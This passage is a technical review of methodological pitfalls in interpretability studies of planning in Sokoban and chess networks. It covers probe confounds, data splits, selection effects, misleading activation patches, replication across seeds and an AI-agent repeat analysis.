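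Both problems apply to Sokoban. A value probe could score well by tracking the number of steps taken. To check, researchers could compare the probe's output on one level with the values from another level of the same length. If the fit barely worsens, the probe is mostly tracking time. A box-right channel is strongly active where the agent is about to push right, and in a good agent those are usually the squares where pushing right has a high value.

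A related mistake is to split the data at random, which can put step 12 of a game in the training set and the nearly identical step 13 in the test set. Bush and colleagues avoided this by testing their probes on separate levels. Zhang and colleagues kept each demonstration entirely in either the training set or the test set.

Zhang and colleagues also trained probes on possible confounds alone. Progress through the attempt and time remaining each gave an r² of 0.03, and task identity gave about zero. The first two scores match because the share of time remaining is one minus progress, so they are equivalent inputs for a linear probe. None of these inputs indicates whether an attempt will fail, so each is a weak baseline on its own.

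A stricter test compared pairs of moments from the same task and time step whose true values differed by at least 0.2. The Pi0.5 probe gave the higher score to the moment with the higher true value in about 92% of pairs. Neither the task nor the number of steps taken can explain this result, but the robot's visible progress might. For example, at step 50, the target is 0.91 in an attempt that succeeds after 60 steps and 0.37 in one that takes 150. A probe could order this pair correctly by detecting how close the robot was to finishing.

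The paper also reports a control with shuffled labels, which scored at chance. Shuffling randomly swaps which moment in each pair counts as the better one, so any probe would score about 50%, whatever it had learned. The control checks the scoring procedure but can't reveal a confound.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes on activations from a language model's written reasoning to predict whether patching them into another run will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with activations from early in the reasoning, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The paper tests for this with two controls. The first gives every activation at a position the same random label. The second shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, then trains a new probe on them. All 50 main probes beat the second control,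 with average margins in AUC of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other. The probes must therefore detect more than position, though the extra signal could still be some other confound.

### Positions the agent avoids

On-policy probing trains a probe on the agent's own games, so the training data includes only positions that the agent reaches. In off-policy probing, something else chooses the moves, usually at random.

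Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, compared the two using small puzzles whose hidden state the researcher always knows. Each puzzle is an automaton, a set of states with a rule for moving between them as symbols arrive. In the "parity" puzzle, the state is whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. The agent sees every symbol but never the state. It usually chooses about half of the symbols, and the rest are random. It receives a reward of 1 if the puzzle ends in an accepting state.

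An agent that plays well may keep the puzzle in only a few states, which makes the state easy to guess. Allchin therefore measures how much a probe improves on always guessing the most common state:

recovery = (accuracy − majority)/(1 − majority)

Suppose an agent keeps a three-state puzzle in one state 80% of the time. A probe with 85% accuracy then has a recovery of only 0.25. With random play, where each state occurs a third of the time, the same accuracy gives a recovery of about 0.78.

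Even with this correction, different quantities may always change together when the agent's experience is narrow. In a good Sokoban agent's own games, for example, the number of boxes on targets is a good guide to value. Off-policy testing separates the two. Researchers could make random pushes at the start of a level, then let the agent play the rest and record the return it collects. The agent must finish the level itself because the value and the plan both depend on its policy.

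Researchers can test random positions with the probe they trained on ordinary play, or they can train a new one. The original probe tests whether the network encodes the information in the same way in unfamiliar positions, while a new probe can show only that the activations contain it in some form. If the original probe fails, the finding may still hold for ordinary play, since training did little to make the network represent positions it never reached.

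Allchin adds a check for missed findings. He trains the same kind of network directly on the correct states, using random play, to see whether it can represent them. On parity, a recurrent network trained this way identified the state perfectly. Trained instead with a weak reinforcement-learning method, the same kind of network scored about 66% of the best possible reward, against 67% for random play, and the state probe was almost at chance. The direct training result shows that the architecture did not cause this failure. If a Sokoban probe finds no value function in a network, this kind of test would show whether the network could have represented one.

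An agent can earn high reward without having learned the state, although Allchin found this only rarely. He also tested new puzzles in which no symbol merges two states into one. In 86 of 103, the agent's activations failed the state probe, and in most of those the reward was also low.

### The best of many attempts

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque et al.) describes an automatic alternative to labelling the channels by hand. For each channel, the method tries different shifts, both signs, and every direction of box or agent movement, then assigns a label if the AUC exceeds 0.95. The description doesn't mention testing the chosen labels on separate levels.

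Testing 25 shifts, two signs and eight kinds of movement gives each channel 400 chances to match by accident. If the data contained only three independent examples of each movement, a channel of pure noise would exceed 0.95 with probability 0.15³/6, or about 0.0006, per attempt. Over 96 channels and 38,400 attempts, we would expect about 22 false matches. With ten independent examples of each movement, we would expect about 0.00001.

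The result is therefore unlikely to be due to chance if the researchers used many levels. But thousands of steps from a few levels would provide much less independent evidence, because the same route appears at every step until the agent completes it. The researchers could remove the inflation by choosing the shift, sign and label on half of the levels and measuring the AUC on the other half.

Testing on separate levels wouldn't catch a label that is wrong for a systematic reason. Suppose a channel is active only at the agent's square, so it contains no information about the next move. Whenever the agent moves right, the square it leaves is the active one. If we compare all 64 squares, the only other active squares are the agent's squares before other moves, at most one in 64. Each of these is a tie and counts as half an error, so the AUC is about 1 − 0.5/64, or 0.99. The channel would pass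 as a next-action channel for all four directions, on old levels and new.

A better test uses only the agent's own squares and measures whether the activation is stronger before a move to the right than before other moves. The same channel would score 0.5 on this test. This error doesn't seem to have affected the next-action channels in the FAR.AI network. The automatic method found three, and Taufeeque and colleagues report that it correctly labelled three of the four known ones.

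The best-of-many problem also affects comparisons between networks. Zhang and colleagues report the best layer for each network, so a network with many layers gets more chances at a high score than a single random projection does. They were more careful with the small trial that led them to sample 16 candidate movements at a time. They described the trial as evidence for the design and didn't count it as a test of the method. Allchin likewise probed the final copy of each network instead of choosing the copy with the best score.

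### Edits that mislead

To check whether the direction of an edit matters and not just its size, Bush and colleagues used random vectors of similar size, and Allchin used a random vector of exactly the same length.

A random vector is a weak control when a layer has many activations. Suppose a layer has 768 activations and only 10 directions in that space affect the move. On average, a random vector has 10/768, or 1.3%, of its squared length in those directions, so its component there is about 11% as long as the whole vector. A meaningful vector would easily have a larger effect, but so would almost any vector that the network normally uses, including one for an unrelated concept. Stricter controls include the vector for a different direction of movement, or the difference between the activations in two real positions.

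An edit may also create activations that the network never produces. In the DRC, every output h lies between −1 and 1, so an edit that sets one to 3 tests a state that can't occur. Researchers can check for this by comparing edited activations with their normal range. Copying activations from another real position keeps each number within its range, but the combination may still be one the network never produces.

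Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, described a less obvious problem that can arise when researchers patch only one direction within the activations. Suppose a layer has two activations, u and d. The first is −1 when a box should go left and +1 when it should go right, but nothing later in the network uses it. The second would affect the output if it changed, but it is always 0. Neither activation therefore plays any part in the choice between left and right.

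Now take a "left" position and patch in the diagonal direction v = (1, 1)/√2 from a "right" position. The formula is

h′ = h + ((h_right − h) · v) v

The difference between the two positions is (2, 0), so the patch adds (1, 1):

| | u | d | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Left" position | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| "Right" position | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "Left" after patching along the diagonal | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The patch changes the output because it uses the difference in u to switch on d, which the network never does by itself. This result can be mistaken for evidence that the network uses the diagonal direction to choose which way to go. Patching both u and d with the values (1, 0) has no effect. It is therefore a warning sign if editing one direction has a larger effect than replacing all the activations, or if an activation changes only when someone edits it. Makelov and colleagues found examples of this kind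 of false finding in language models.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) showed that explanations most researchers would accept can also count as illusions under Makelov and colleagues' definition. They attributed the cases found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and tested their directions. The reply is a good reason not to reject every edit that fits the definition, but it doesn't affect the arithmetic above, so researchers still have to check whether the network itself ever uses the pathway that an edit switches on.

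The risk is highest when researchers train a direction to change the output as much as possible, because the training will use any dormant pathway that increases the change. Probe vectors are safer because each training update adds a multiple of the activations to the probe's weights. An activation that is always 0 therefore never gains weight, although some of its random starting weight can remain. The main patching tests in chess avoid the problem by replacing all 768 activations at a square.

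### One network or several

Training the same architecture from another random starting point can give a different result. In Allchin's experiments, five networks trained on the same counting puzzle with the same method identified the state more accurately than guessing by an average of 15 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 3 to 27 points. Someone who tested only one of them could have concluded either that the method teaches the state or that it doesn't.

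Taufeeque and colleagues trained four further DRC(3,3) networks and labelled their channels with the automatic method. The first row is the network they had already studied by hand:

| Network | Box | Agent | Long-term | Short-term | Grid next action | Pooled next action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 31 | 7 | 5 | 33 | 3 | 4 |
| Second | 21 | 7 | 2 | 26 | 3 | 3 |
| Third | 28 | 8 | 5 | 31 | 4 | 4 |
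| Fourth | 27 | 8 | 5 | 30 | 4 | 3 |
| Fifth | 27 | 6 | 5 | 28 | 3 | 3 |

The similar counts suggest that training usually produces this kind of representation, but the labels are approximate. In the original network, the automatic method found the box and agent channels with an F1 of 73.7% against the hand-made labels. Both lists have 38 channels if the hand-made one includes the eight next-action channels. If those are the lists compared, they share 28 channels, so the automatic method would have labeled ten channels wrongly and missed ten.

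The division between box channels and agent channels is even less reliable. The automatic method found 31 box channels in the original network, whereas Taufeeque and colleagues found 20 by hand. The two kinds of channel are easy to confuse because the agent moves in the same direction as any box it pushes. Nobody labelled the other four networks by hand, so the method's accuracy on them is unknown.

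The kernels provide better evidence, because the automatic method assigns labels from activations without using the weights. When Taufeeque and colleagues averaged the kernels between box channels with the same label, they found the forward and backward extension patterns in every network. Wrong labels would tend to blur these averages, so they are unlikely to have created the patterns. The evidence for competition between directions is slightly weaker. Taufeeque and colleagues report it in all four further networks in the main text, but in the detailed results they report the characteristic pattern only in "most networks".

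The replication doesn't include the experiments that show what the channels do. The resets, the edits to the agent's moves and the tests of backtracking used only the original network. All five networks also have the same architecture and play the same game.

Taufeeque and colleagues also followed the competition kernels through the original network's training. They compared "self", the average weight from a direction to itself, with "cross", the average weight between different directions:

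(self − cross)/(|self| + |cross|)

The score rose from about −1 to +1 by 19 million steps, less than 1% of training, and the paper concludes that the full structure had emerged by then. But the score is +1 whenever the self weight is positive and the cross weight is negative, regardless of their size. Weights of 0.005 and −0.002 score the same as 0.5 and −0.2, which are roughly the values at the end of training. The score therefore shows when the weights took on the right signs, but they kept growing long afterwards.

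### A repeat analysis by AI agents

In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) had groups of AI agents study emergent planning. Their system, Station, runs six language-model agents that propose experiments, write up their results and read one another's papers. Du and Chung gave the agents the Sokoban environment and a trained network, and asked them whether such networks form plans and how the plans guide behaviour. The agents had no internet access and didn't receive the paper by Bush and colleagues.

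Du and Chung had divided that paper's main findings into 11 parts. Over three runs, Station recovered 75.8% of them on average:

| Kind of finding | Parts | Recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Probing | 4 | 99.1% |
| How plans form and change | 4 | 63.9% |
| Interventions | 3 | 60.5% |

The agents didn't recover the finding that plans grow from both boxes and targets. Other AI research systems recovered between 6.1% and 19.2% of the parts in total.

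This isn't independent confirmation. Du and Chung took the experimental set-up, including the network, from the original study, so the result can't show that another network would develop the same plans. Stephen Chung is an author of both papers. Some of the language models may have been trained on the original paper, since it appeared in April 2025 and their knowledge cut-offs run from January 2025 to January 2026. Du and Chung reply that the other systems and direct prompting failed to recover most of the findings, and that a finding counted only if the agents backed it with experiments. Even so, if a model could recall the paper, that would help it choose which experiments to try.

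The scoring also gave the agents no credit for contradicting a finding, just as it gave them none for a finding they never looked for. The score of 75.8% therefore measures how much of the original account the agents reproduced, not how often they found evidence against it. The missing result on two-way growth is equally hard to interpret, though Du and Chung attribute it to the agents' difficulty building on their earlier findings.

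The study is still useful as a repeat analysis. In all three runs, the agents chose their own probing targets and ran their own experiments, and they found future moves in the activations almost every time. This makes it less likely that the original probing result came from a programming error or an unusual choice of analysis.

### Which checks the main studies ran

The table compares three studies: Bush and colleagues on Sokoban, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* on the FAR.AI network, and Jenner and colleagues on chess. A dash means the check isn't among the study's main reported tests.

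| Check | Bush and colleagues | *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* | Jenner and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline from the raw input | Probes on one square and on 3×3 squares of the board | Regression on five features of the current board | – |
| Untrained network | Partly: copies from early in training | – | Yes, for the probe |
| Control task with random labels | – | – | – |
| Control for elapsed time | Partly: the agent stood still while the plan improved | – | Not needed: one pass on a single position |
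| Positions outside the player's own games | Hand-made and altered levels | Hand-made levels and edited memory | Lichess puzzles and altered versions of them |
| Selection and testing on separate data | Yes, for the probes | None described for the automatic labels | Partly: Cruz later tested the same attention head on longer lines |
| Comparison edits | Random vectors of similar size | Random groups of path channels for the resets, none for the edits to moves | Other squares, attention heads and attention weights |
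| Realistic activations | Partly: tried several strengths | Yes for the resets, which used values recomputed from a real observation | Yes: activations from a real, slightly altered position |
| Other networks | Preliminary probing of other architectures | Four further seeds, for channels, kernels and competition | – |
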